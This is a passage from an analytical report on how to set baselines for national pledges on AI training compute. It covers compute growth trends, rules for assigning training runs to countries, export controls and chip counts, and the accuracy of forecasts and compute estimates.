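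If the newer figure is right, AlphaGo Zero was only the fifth-largest model in that list when it came out, and the stall that Lyzhov saw never happened. Analysts would also no longer need to debate excluding AlphaGo Zero. A single revised estimate can remove what looked like a turning point in the worldwide trend, and a national series with far fewer models would be even more sensitive to such a revision.

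### Where the record thins out

In the November 2026 copy of *Records*, only 1,429 of 3,731 models, or 38 percent, have a figure for training compute. The missing figures are concentrated among the leading closed models, so they matter more than random gaps would.

The largest published estimate of training compute is about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. In September 2026, Epoch AI still named it as the largest known training run. The list behind the 428-model fit has no figure for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 or Gemini 2.5, though all three came out before it ends. Google's most recent large language model on the list is Gemini 1.5 Pro, from February 2024. The largest listed model released after Grok 4 is Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, with about a thirtieth of Grok 4's compute.

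The companies probably disclose too little to support an estimate. Slow data entry is an unlikely explanation, since Epoch AI generally adds major models within two weeks. Outsiders have made informal guesses about closed models from 2026, some above $10^{27}$ FLOP, but a search found no published estimate with a documented method.

The dashboard's figure of 5x a year is therefore less current than its date suggests. The dashboard also puts total growth since 2020 at about 10,000x. At 5x a year, that would take 5.7 years, from the start of 2020 to the autumn of 2025 (own calculation). Both figures are rounded, but they fit a series whose last large models date from 2025.

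If the largest runs of 2026 are missing from the data, smaller models take their places in the top five or ten, and the recent slope comes out too low. But companies may have temporarily stopped increasing the size of their runs, in which case an extrapolation from 2025 would be too high.

There is some evidence that this growth has paused. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, reports Epoch AI's finding that GPT-5 used less compute for pretraining than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Pretraining is the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of data. OpenAI had found that it could get comparable improvements more cheaply by using compute in a later phase that teaches the model to reason.

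Hardware was a constraint too. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025, and that a pretraining run of $10^{27}$ FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them, probably more. Such a run would have tied up around half of the company's chips for three months, while OpenAI also needed them for customers and experiments. Josh You expected no new pretraining run of that size until 2027. Growth of four- to fivefold a year from Grok 4 would put the largest run at about $3 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP by September 2026 (own calculation). The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the second also includes training after pretraining, but growth may have fallen below the trend.

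Chip sales suggest the same thing. According to the dashboard, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. If the largest training run keeps growing 5x a year while the supply of chips grows 2.5x, it must double its share of the chips each year or run for longer, which companies can sustain for a few years but not indefinitely.

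Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model in the database above $10^{26}$ FLOP, and Epoch AI extrapolates to about 30 such models by the start of 2027. The 428-model list has three so far. If the count is still low in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether companies trained fewer large models or only stopped disclosing enough to identify them.

The worldwide baseline is well supported up to mid-2025, but any later figure, including today's, is an extrapolation. This affects how any pledge a government makes now can be judged. Judging a ceiling for 2030 would mean extrapolating over about five years instead of four, and the extra year alone accounts for a four- to fivefold change in compute.

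## Assigning training compute to countries

The worldwide record combines all countries, so a national baseline needs a rule for deciding which training runs belong to the country making the pledge. Large runs often involve several countries. At Sines in Portugal, for example, Epoch AI's list of large data centres names Nscale, a British company, as the owner and Microsoft as the user. The site had the equivalent of about 32,000 H100 chips in April 2026, and Epoch AI projects 470,000 for September 2027. A model trained there could count for Portugal, Britain or the United States.

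Some of the possible rules follow powers that governments already have. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, describes the relevant principles of international law. Counting by data-centre location corresponds to the territorial principle, under which a state has jurisdiction over conduct on its territory or with substantial effects there. Counting by the headquarters of the developer or the chips' owner corresponds to the nationality principle, under which a state can also reach data centres abroad through the companies that operate them. Either principle is a sensible basis for a pledge, because a government can only keep promises about things it controls, but together they often give two governments a claim to the same training run.

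### Counting Gemini

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and belongs to an American company. Google formed it in April 2023 by merging London-based DeepMind with its own research group Google Brain. In December 2023 it released Gemini Ultra, which Epoch AI estimates took $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train, more than twice its estimate for GPT-4. The table applies each attribution rule to Gemini Ultra.

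| Attribution rule | Country Gemini Ultra counts for | FLOP added to the British total |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters of the laboratory | Britain | $5 \times 10^{25}$ |
| Headquarters of the parent company | United States | 0 |
| Headquarters of any developer, with both countries on record | Both, in full | $5 \times 10^{25}$ |
| Location of the data centre | Probably the United States | Probably 0 |
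| Owner of the chips | United States | 0 |
| User of the chips | Britain if the user is the laboratory, the United States if it is Google | $5 \times 10^{25}$ or 0 |
| Equal shares | Half to each | $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ |

The location entry is an inference. Every site that Epoch AI's data-centre list associates with Google DeepMind is in the United States, but the list starts in August 2024, after Gemini Ultra came out, and it doesn't record which site trained which model.

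The chips' owner is easier to establish, because Google DeepMind uses its parent company's hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns the equivalent of around 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total.

Counting by user again raises the question of headquarters, because each user must also be assigned to a country. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts Google DeepMind's use in December 2025 at about 1.6 million H100 equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 1.0 to 2.5 million. The interval is wide because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between the laboratory, cloud customers and other products. If Google DeepMind is counted as British because its headquarters are in London, Britain accounts for about 8 percent of the world's AI compute (own calculation), although very little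 of the world's AI compute is located there.

Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* divides each multinational model's training compute equally among the countries associated with it, so that national shares add up to 100 percent. This is useful for totals, but a ceiling pledge usually limits the largest single run, and splitting Gemini Ultra between two countries gives each a figure half the size of the actual run.

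Whether a pledge requires any restraint can depend on the rule used to assign compute to countries. Suppose Britain had promised at the end of 2023 to keep every training run below $10^{26}$ FLOP until the end of 2025. If compute is assigned to the country where the laboratory has its headquarters, and Google DeepMind's compute grows from Gemini Ultra at the company's historical 4.9x a year, the baseline at the end of 2025 is $1.2 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP. The ceiling then has a depth of about 1.1 (own calculation). If compute is assigned to the country where the parent company has its headquarters, Gemini doesn't count as British, and the pledge is empty unless another British developer was on course to reach the ceiling.

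Published country counts already depend on a rule for assigning models to countries, which readers can easily miss. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) uses the location of the primary organisation behind each model. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter relaying Epoch AI's data, lists 104 notable language models for the United States in 2025 and two for Britain. Google DeepMind alone released more than two language models that year, so the count presumably includes most of them under the United States.

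For a British ceiling, it is probably best to assign compute by the laboratory's headquarters, since the British government can regulate a company in London wherever its chips are. The United States could cover the same runs in its own pledge by regulating Google. Overlapping ceilings do no harm, because the run has to satisfy both. With expansion pledges, two countries could each claim credit for the same chips, so assigning compute by the chips' location is safer.

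### Epoch AI's study of China

China has enough large models to support its own trend, which Epoch AI has fitted to data from 7 January 2025. Epoch AI counts a model as Chinese if at least one of its developers is headquartered in the People's Republic. A joint project between a Chinese developer and an American university therefore counts as Chinese, even if it ran on chips in the United States.

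Epoch AI started with 485 Chinese models and 1,748 others. It used its full database because Chinese models have historically been less likely to meet the criteria for a notable model. For 11 important models with no compute figure, such as GPT-4o, it estimated compute from benchmark scores, which made no noticeable difference to the main results. From each group it kept the models that ranked among that group's ten largest at release. It then kept only language and multimodal models (those that also handle images or other media) released since 2018, which left 49 Chinese models and 60 others.

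For each group, Epoch AI fitted a straight line, a line with one bend and a line with one jump, requiring at least ten AI models on each side of a bend or jump. It normally chose the shape with the lowest BIC, a score that penalises extra complexity. If two shapes were within 2 points of each other, it chose the one that predicted held-out data better, or the simpler one if their results on that data were also within 5 percent of each other.

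The preferred trend line for Chinese models bends in October 2021 and rises 2.9x a year after that, while the preferred line for other models rises 4.8x a year throughout. The table compares these rates with the alternatives and shows how much further China would fall behind over five years at each pair of rates (own calculation).

| Fit | China | Elsewhere | Growth of the gap over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
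| Preferred shapes, ten largest models | 2.9x a year | 4.8x a year | 12-fold |
| Lowest BIC, ten largest models | 3.5x a year | 4.3x a year | 2.8-fold |
| Single largest model at each time | 3.1x a year | 4.2x a year | 4.6-fold |

China's growth is slower in all three fits, but by different amounts. Epoch AI's selection rules allow the preferred shape to differ from the lowest-BIC shape only if their BIC scores are less than 2 points apart. A gap that small means odds of less than 3 to 1 in favour of either shape (own calculation), so the data hardly distinguish a Chinese slope of 2.9x a year from one of 3.5x. Over a five-year pledge, that difference alone changes the baseline by a factor of 2.6, or 0.4 orders of magnitude.

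The results also depend on the requirement of ten models per segment, which Epoch AI calls somewhat arbitrary. With a minimum of five, the line for the other models bends in late 2019 and rises 4.4x a year afterwards. Epoch AI also warns that its coverage of Chinese models may be worse, though it thinks the problem is limited for the largest ones.

A limited search found no newer fit of the Chinese trend. At 2.9x a year, Chinese models would have needed two years to reach the other trend's January 2025 level, which implies a gap of about 8-fold. The lowest-BIC fit implies about 6.5-fold. If both pairs of trends had continued, the gap by autumn 2026 would have been between 9-fold and 20-fold (own calculation). As a rough check, *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an Institute for Progress figure of roughly 16-fold for the American advantage in training compute. This is consistent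 with the extrapolation, but it is second-hand and the institute may have measured something different, so it can't show which slope is right.

### Export controls and the Chinese slope

Chinese developers have relied heavily on foreign chips. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that, of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024, over 90 percent were trained on Western hardware. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, which might explain the slower Chinese growth.

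The fitted bend comes a year too early for that explanation. The mismatch is actually longer than a year, because the first models released after the controls used chips that developers already had. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) recounts earlier US measures, including controls on chipmaking equipment and the 2019 listing of Huawei. But Chinese companies could still buy Nvidia's best chips in 2021, so these measures probably did little to slow training by then. A more plausible cause is the end of a catch-up phase, like the one that ended for language models worldwide around 2020, though this is a conjecture.

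The chip controls may still have lowered the Chinese slope. Epoch AI's method allows only one bend or jump, so a further slowdown in 2023 or 2024 would lower the slope of the whole segment after October 2021 rather than appear as a separate bend. The 2.9x figure therefore averages about a year without the controls and a little over two years with them.

For much of that time the controls were weak. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports that Nvidia designed two chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, which had roughly the arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100 but slower connections to other chips. Chinese customers bought about 120,000 of each before the United States banned them in October 2023. Nvidia then sold the H20, which had about 15 percent of the arithmetic speed of its contemporary, the H200. Strict controls on new purchases applied for only the last 15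 months of Epoch AI's data, and developers could keep using chips they had already bought.

The baseline for a Chinese pledge should include the effect of the controls if they would continue without the pledge. In that case, an estimate of China's compute growth without controls would overstate how much the pledge limits growth.

Judging a pledge gets harder if China accepts a ceiling on training compute in exchange for an end to chip export controls. A lack of chips might have kept China's largest training run below the ceiling without the deal, so the pledge would look empty against that baseline. But the deal also gives China more chips, so the ceiling may then hold it back. An analyst would have to judge the ceiling and the end of the controls together, since neither has a meaningful baseline of its own.

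The trend stops in January 2025, so it also does not reflect several later changes in American and Chinese policy. In April 2025 the United States began to require a licence for the H20. It lifted the restriction in July, but China then restricted H20 imports. On 16 November 2026 the United States issued a rule on compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, which ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* describes in detail. Suppliers now need a licence to send chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. ChinaTalk expects a large effect if the Commerce Department enforces the rule, but doubts whether it will.

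### Who hosts, owns and uses the chips

Expansion pledges are about installed capacity, for which more national figures exist. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 systems, each with at least 1 percent of the performance of the largest system of its time. Systems located in the United States had about 75 percent of the dataset's total performance in March 2025 and those in China 15 percent, while Britain, Germany and Japan had marginal shares. The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, though Pilz and colleagues believe the distribution is broadly representative. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat Epoch AI's figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds.

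Customs records offer another way to count by location. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* combines them with data on domestic production to estimate that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. The American share of new compute was 60 to 63 percent from 2022 to 2024, 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that relays Epoch AI's yearly figures. A country's share can shrink while its capacity grows quickly, so a falling share is not evidence of restraint.

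Counting compute by who owns the chips makes China's share look smaller. According to Epoch AI, Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It averaged two methods. Tracing chips that left legitimate supply chains gave about 530,000, and estimating sales on China's grey market gave about 700,000. The main unknown is the share of smuggling that is discovered, which Epoch AI assumed to be between 10 and 80 percent. Adding the central estimate, around 3 percent of the world's AI compute,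 raises China's share from just over 5 percent to more than 8 percent.

ChinaTalk also counts chips rented abroad, which it estimates at about 1 million H100 equivalents (0.6 to 1.8 million). Its total for China is 2.8 million (1.8 to 4.8 million), or about 14 percent of a world total of 20 million (own calculation).

| What counts | United States | China | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of leading AI supercomputers | About 75% | 15% | March 2025 |
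| Country where new chips end up | 72% | About 10% | 2022 to mid-2026 |
| Owner of the chips | 71% for five companies alone | Just over 5% | End of 2025 |
| Owned and smuggled chips | No comparable figure | Over 8% | End of 2025 |
| Owned, smuggled and rented chips | No comparable figure | About 14% | Early 2026 |

China's share nearly triples between the narrowest count and the broadest, but the rows come from different datasets, so the rules don't explain all of the differences between them. The share also depends on the unit. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses the same ownership database and gets about 11 percent for China, because it measures in gigawatts of electric power and Chinese chips use more electricity per operation.

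None of the Chinese totals is firm. The second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also arrived at 2.8 million by estimating how many chips China's AI services would need, but the match depends on its assumption that 20 percent of the chips are in use at any moment. At 10 or 30 percent, both within its stated range, the total would be 5.6 million or 1.9 million (own calculation). The smuggling estimates can also change sharply when new cases emerge. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after American prosecutors charged people connected with the server maker Supermicro with diverting chips worth about $2.5 billion.

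These problems affect the training-compute trend much less. When Epoch AI calculates a model's compute from its parameters and training tokens, it doesn't need to know where the chips were or how the developer got them, so a Chinese model trained on smuggled or rented chips enters the Chinese series with its full compute. The main risk is concealment, since a developer with illegal chips has a reason to publish less about its training runs, and a model with no compute figure is left out of the trend.

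Training abroad matters much more if compute is assigned by location. A Chinese company that trains a model in Malaysia adds to Malaysia's total, so China could meet a location-based ceiling by moving its largest runs abroad. Early in 2026, ChinaTalk thought connection delays probably prevented Chinese developers from using chips rented abroad for large-scale training. By November it estimated that rented clusters made up a third of the compute China could use to train its most advanced models, and a fifth of its total supply. It also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which suggests that six leading models from four Chinese laboratories were trained on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which those laboratories can only rent or smuggle.

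The American rule on rented compute uses another method, treating a user as Chinese if its ultimate parent company is Chinese. By the same test, Google DeepMind is American.

### Countries with too few models

Most countries don't have enough large models for a trend of their own. In MUFG's figures for 2025, South Korea had nine notable language models and Europe had six, compared with China's 62. France therefore had at most six, and the United Arab Emirates isn't on the chart. Epoch AI requires at least ten models per segment, so a line with one bend needs at least 20. South Korea's nine models would be too few for even one segment, even if they all had compute figures, which many models in Epoch AI's database lack.

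Countries could accumulate enough models over several years, and the arithmetic of trend-fitting shows how long that might take. If $n$ models are spread evenly over $T$ years and scatter around the line with standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard error of the slope is approximately

$$\mathrm{SE}(b) \approx \frac{\sqrt{12}\,\sigma}{T\sqrt{n}}$$

For frontier models worldwide, Epoch AI's average squared error of about 0.5 implies a scatter $\sigma$ of about 0.7 orders of magnitude. If a country had ten models over three years with the same scatter, and its true growth rate were 4.5x a year, the 90 percent interval for the fitted slope would run from about 1.7x to 12x a year (own calculation). Over a five-year pledge, growth at the two ends would produce compute levels more than four orders of magnitude apart. With 50 models over six years, the interval would narrow to 3.6x to 5.6x a year.

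Doubling the period covered by the data halves the error in a country's estimated trend, while doubling the number of models reduces it by only 30 percent. A government that wants a usable national baseline for 2030 therefore can't get one by funding many models in 2027.

In small countries, a single project can also greatly change the compute trend. In its data-centre list, Epoch AI projects that Stargate UAE, which the Emirati company G42 owns and OpenAI will use, will grow from about 250,000 H100 equivalents in December 2026 to 2 million in January 2028. A trend fitted to the Emirates' compute before the project would miss this growth, and a trend fitted afterwards would extrapolate an eightfold increase that may never happen again. An analyst would do better to list planned projects and estimate how likely each is to go ahead.

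### Borrowing a slope

If a country has no usable data series, the growth rate of the world or of a single company can be used instead. The table shows Epoch AI's rounded growth ranges for the worldwide trend and for three companies, along with the growth they imply over five years (own calculation). The worldwide range is Epoch AI's summary of several fits, not a confidence interval, so it is too narrow for this comparison.

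| Slope borrowed | Range per year | Growth over five years | Spread in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide trend | 4x to 5x | 1,000-fold to 3,100-fold | 0.5 |
| Google DeepMind | 4x to 6x | 1,000-fold to 7,800-fold | 0.9 |
| Meta AI | 5x to 10x | 3,100-fold to 100,000-fold | 1.5 |
| OpenAI | 3x to 10x | 240-fold to 100,000-fold | 2.6 |

These spreads come from parameter bands, so the prediction bands would be wider still.

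A company's slope makes most sense as a national baseline where one company accounts for nearly all of a country's large models, as Google DeepMind does for Britain if models are assigned by the location of the laboratory's headquarters. But to get a series going back to 2012, Epoch AI combined DeepMind's models with those of Google Brain, Google Research and Google itself, so the slope mostly reflects how much compute an American company chose to use.

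The narrow range for Google DeepMind also depends on fitting a straight line. A line that bends in January 2018 gives recent growth of 3.5x a year (2.5–9.7), and a line with a jump at the same date gives 5.2x (4.2–14.0). The line with the jump had a much better BIC than the straight one, by 34 points. Epoch AI kept the straight line because neither alternative predicted held-out models better.

Applying the worldwide slope to a country assumes that the country will stay the same distance behind the frontier. China fell further behind between 2021 and early 2025, despite having far more chips than France or South Korea. This suggests that the worldwide slope is too steep for most countries that follow the leaders. It may be too shallow for a country that is catching up, as the rapid rise of language models before 2020 suggests.

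A borrowed growth rate also needs a starting point. If a country's largest run so far is $10^{24}$ FLOP, growth of 4.5x a year takes it to about $2 \times 10^{27}$ in five years (own calculation). If the country has never trained a large model, there is no starting figure to multiply. A cautious analyst could calculate the depth of a ceiling twice, first assuming that the country's largest run stays at its present size and then assuming that the country reaches the worldwide frontier by the target date. A ceiling above the frontier at that date will almost certainly not constrain the country. A ceiling below the country's present largest run almost certainly will, provided the country would otherwise have kept training models of that size. For ceilings in between, the verdict depends largely on the borrowed growth rate.

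Pledges to expand computing capacity should be compared with the growth rate of capacity, which has been slower than that of training compute. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5x a year from 2019 to 2025 (2.4–2.7). Leading company systems grew 2.7x a year and leading public-sector systems 1.9x. Suppose a government pledges to make its largest public AI supercomputer twenty times as powerful in five years. Compared with the present machine, the pledge has a depth of 1.3 orders of magnitude. But growth of 1.9x a year gives a 25-fold increase over the same period, so the pledged increase is slightly below the public-sector trend (own calculation).

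## How well past extrapolations predicted, and how wide the uncertainty is

A baseline for 2030 is a forecast, so the accuracy of earlier forecasts of training compute matters. The best-known early trend was a poor predictor of later growth. In 2018, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* put the doubling time at 3.4 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year, and gave several reasons why this could continue. Start-ups were designing faster AI chips, researchers were finding ways to run more chips in parallel, and the hardware for the largest runs still cost less than ten million dollars. OpenAI argued only that nobody should be confident the trend would end in the short term.

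The trend did end in the short term. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022) reports that the trend implied the largest model at the time of GPT-3's release in May 2020 would take about 20,000 petaFLOPS-days to train. (One petaFLOPS-day is $10^{15}$ operations a second for a day, or $8.64 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP.) GPT-3 took about 3,600. A year after GPT-3's release, Lyzhov estimated in *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* that keeping up with the trend would require a run about 100 times the size of GPT-3 and cost $0.2 to $1.5 billion. Nobody is known to have trained such a model that year.

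Lohn and Musser also calculated how long the trend could have lasted. At the cloud prices of the time, the largest run would have cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson by May 2023 and more than annual US GDP by June 2026. Even if compute per dollar doubled every two years, the cost would have passed US GDP by May 2027. Chips would have run out sooner, because by the end of 2025 a single run would have needed every AI chip in every data centre for three years. If they had undercounted the chips tenfold, this would have happened only a year later.

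This part of their analysis has held up well, their expectations about what would follow less so. They expected progress to come from more modest increases in compute, and they described congestion between processors as arguably the main obstacle to larger models. But Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3 (own calculation). Forecasters can use physical or financial limits to rule out a growth rate, but not to predict the rate that will replace it.

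### Testing the current trend

Epoch AI tested its estimate of four- to fivefold annual growth by extrapolating from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, the two largest models known in May 2024. The table shows those results alongside extrapolations calculated for this report, which use other growth rates or extend to one later model.

| Model | Estimated FLOP | At 4x to 5x a year | At 3.2x or 6.9x a year | OpenAI's 2018 trend |
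|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | $2 \times 10^{25}$ | $1 \times 10^{25}$ to $3 \times 10^{25}$ | $8 \times 10^{24}$ or $7 \times 10^{25}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{27}$ |
| Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | $5 \times 10^{25}$ | $4 \times 10^{25}$ to $8 \times 10^{25}$ | $1.8 \times 10^{25}$ or $2.7 \times 10^{26}$ | $1 \times 10^{28}$ |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | $5 \times 10^{26}$ | $4 \times 10^{26}$ to $1.1 \times 10^{27}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{26}$ or $6 \times 10^{27}$ | $5 \times 10^{29}$ |

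Epoch AI fitted the 4x to 5x growth rates to data that included GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, so that column's impressive results for those two models are not real forecasts. A forecaster in June 2020 would have had only the earlier data, which gave growth of 3.2x a year for notable models (90 percent interval 2.7–3.8) and 6.9x for frontier models (5.9–8.0). The choice between the two samples changes the prediction for Gemini Ultra by a factor of 15.

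The whole projected range, from 3.2x to 6.9x, is still reasonably consistent with what happened, as Epoch AI says, but neither of the two fits did well separately. For Gemini Ultra, the frontier-model interval implies between $1.6 \times 10^{26}$ and $4.5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, and the notable-model interval implies between $1 \times 10^{25}$ and $3.3 \times 10^{25}$ (own calculation). Epoch AI's estimate of $5 \times 10^{25}$ falls outside both. The frontier fit was too high because its average included the fast growth before 2018, and in 2020 there were only two years of data from after the slowdown.

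Grok 4 is a fairer test because it came out more than a year after Epoch AI published its range. Extrapolating from Gemini Ultra gives $4.5 \times 10^{26}$ to $6.5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP for July 2025 (own calculation), and the estimate for Grok 4, $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, falls within those bounds.

The result depends heavily on the date of the test, though. Gemini Ultra remained the largest model with a published compute estimate for 14 months, until xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025 with more than nine times the compute. Just before that release, the record was one-seventh to one-fifth of the trend value (own calculation), and anyone checking then might have concluded that growth had stopped. Epoch AI had calculated that at 4x a year the top models would pass $10^{26}$ FLOP in 2024, which was slightly too early. The compute used in the largest run grows in jumps, so a pledge's target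 date can easily fall between two of them.

### Forecasting how many models cross a threshold

Some forecasts predict the number of models above a threshold instead of the size of the largest one. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, start with the total compute available for AI worldwide. They assume it grows about 4.1x a year, a weighted average of 6.3x from data on past training and 3.4x from a separate analysis of chip supply. They give the lower figure three times as much weight and admit that the weights are subjective. They assign 40 percent of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028.

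Kumar and Manning then divide the training compute among models of different sizes. In the data for 2017 to 2023, they find that each tenfold range of model sizes receives about ten times as much compute as the range below it, so models within a factor of ten of the largest receive about 90 percent of the total. They also assume how much of a year's training compute goes into the largest run. GPT-3 accounted for 46 percent of the recorded total in 2020, but Google's Minerva accounted for only 15 percent in 2022, so they vary this share between roughly 5 and 50 percent and run the simulation 1,000 times.

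A simplified version shows which assumptions matter. If the share of compute going to models of size $x$ or less is $x/M$, where $M$ is the largest run of the year, then the number of models above a threshold $m$ is approximately

$$N(>m) \approx \frac{1}{L}\,\ln\frac{M}{m}$$

where $L$ is the largest run's share of the year's training compute (own derivation). Kumar and Manning's typical value for $L$ is about 0.16. For models within a factor of ten of the largest, the formula gives between 14 and 15 a year, in line with their own median of 14 to 16. The overall growth rate drops out of this count entirely. It matters for a fixed threshold, because it determines how far $M$ has moved past $m$.

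Kumar and Manning checked the method against the years 2020 to 2023, and all 24 counts they compared fell within its 90 percent intervals. For example, the database has 19 models above $10^{24}$ FLOP by the end of 2023, and the method gives 22, with an interval from 13 to 44. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they chose the parameters using data from the same years, and for several of the counts the method only had to predict zero models above a threshold that nobody was near.

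Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), published a month later, takes a similar approach. Its median scenario continues past trends, and its conservative and aggressive scenarios represent plausible extremes. The table compares the cumulative number of models above $10^{26}$ FLOP in both publications.

| By the end of | Kumar and Manning's median (90% interval) | Median scenario | Conservative and aggressive scenarios |
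|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 7 (3–11) | 10 | Not stated |
| 2026 | 24 (12–38) | About 30 | About 10 and 80 |
| 2027 | 47 (27–81) | 80 | Not stated |
| 2028 | 81 (45–148) | Not stated | Not stated |
| 2029 | Not forecast | 235 | 61 and 528 |

The two forecasts mostly agree, but both extrapolate from the same database, so the agreement adds little.

The list behind Epoch AI's fit to 428 models has only three above $10^{26}$ FLOP, the latest from July 2025. That is at the bottom of Kumar and Manning's interval and well below Epoch AI's ten. With a largest run of $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, the simplified formula would give about ten models for the year (own calculation). Either the largest run took a much bigger share of the year's compute than Kumar and Manning assumed, or the list is missing several large models. Missing models must explain at least part of the gap, because the list has no figures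 for several leading closed models.

The forecast looks better at the lower threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP. Epoch AI had identified 33 models above it by about the middle of 2025, already within Kumar and Manning's interval of 32 to 64 for the end of the year. It had found another 22 that it thought were probably below the threshold but might be above it. A search found no complete count for the end of 2025 at either threshold, so nobody can score these forecasts properly yet.

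Epoch AI also backtested its method. Its predictions of the number of new models in 2024 were off by an average of five across four thresholds when it used data up to 2022, and by 8.5 when it used data up to 2019. But the backtest only extrapolated the trend in compute, and did not test the more elaborate version of the method, which calculates compute from investment, chips and training time.

### How accurate a single estimate is

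A country that honours a demanding pledge may not appear to do so at first, because outsiders can only estimate its training compute. In 2018, OpenAI aimed for estimates within a factor of two or three of the true figure. Epoch AI infers the compute of some closed models from their benchmark scores. It tested this method by holding out models with known compute and estimating their compute from their scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent interval from 1.1 to 5.0. For the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 times the true figure.

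Epoch AI labels its estimates as high-precision, low-precision or speculative, and the difference matters a lot near a threshold. Its speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4 is $1.5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, but it thinks the true value is probably between $5 \times 10^{25}$ and $2 \times 10^{26}$. Under a ceiling of $10^{26}$ FLOP, no one outside Anthropic could say whether that model complied.

Some errors are also systematic. Benchmark-based estimates of training compute are too high for models trained with more efficient methods, so Epoch AI declined to infer a figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro. An analyst who ignored this bias could conclude that a country was keeping up with the trend when it was actually training smaller models.

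Suppose a country cuts its growth rate from $g_1$ to $g_2$. The gap between its actual compute and the old trend exceeds an error factor $e$ after

$$t = \frac{\ln e}{\ln (g_1/g_2)}$$

years. A threefold error is a reasonable middle value. The table gives the waiting times (own calculation).

| Change in yearly growth | Threefold error | Fivefold error |
|---|---|---|
| From 5x to 4x | 4.9 years | 7.2 years |
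| From 5x to 3x | 2.2 years | 3.2 years |
| From 5x to 2x | 1.2 years | 1.8 years |
| From 5x to no growth | 8 months | 1 year |

A freeze on the size of training runs would therefore be detectable within about a year, but a modest slowdown could go undetected for most of a five-year pledge. Two years between reviews would be slightly too short to detect even a cut from 5x to 3x. Averaging over more models would reduce random errors and make a slowdown detectable sooner, but it wouldn't reduce errors that all point the same way, and most countries have few large models to average.

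### From a parameter band to a prediction band

Epoch AI's interval of 4x to 6x a year for frontier language models covers uncertainty only in the average growth rate. Starting from Grok 4's $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, those rates give $3.2 \times 10^{28}$ to $1.1 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP after three years and $5.1 \times 10^{29}$ to $3.9 \times 10^{30}$ after five (own calculation). These ranges don't account for errors in the data.

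A prediction band adds the scatter around the line. If the slope has a standard error of $s_b$ and models scatter around the line with standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard deviation of a forecast $h$ years ahead is roughly

$$s(h) = \sqrt{(h\,s_b)^2 + \sigma^2}$$

with everything in orders of magnitude. The error from the slope grows each year, while the scatter stays the same. An interval of 4x to 6x implies a slope error of about 0.05 orders of magnitude a year. Frontier models scatter by about 0.7, according to the cross-validation described earlier, and this figure already includes the errors in their compute estimates.

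A scatter of 0.7 is probably too large for the largest run alone, because the ten largest models include some far below the record. But the record itself was 0.7 to 0.8 below the trend just before Grok 3. The table therefore also shows the result with half the scatter (own calculation, assuming median growth of 5x a year and a bell-shaped distribution).

| Years after July 2025 | Parameter band | 90% prediction band, scatter 0.35 | 90% prediction band, scatter 0.7 |
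|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $3.2 \times 10^{28}$ to $1.1 \times 10^{29}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{28}$ to $2.7 \times 10^{29}$ | $4 \times 10^{27}$ to $9 \times 10^{29}$ |
| 5 | $5.1 \times 10^{29}$ to $3.9 \times 10^{30}$ | $3 \times 10^{29}$ to $8 \times 10^{30}$ | $9 \times 10^{28}$ to $3 \times 10^{31}$ |

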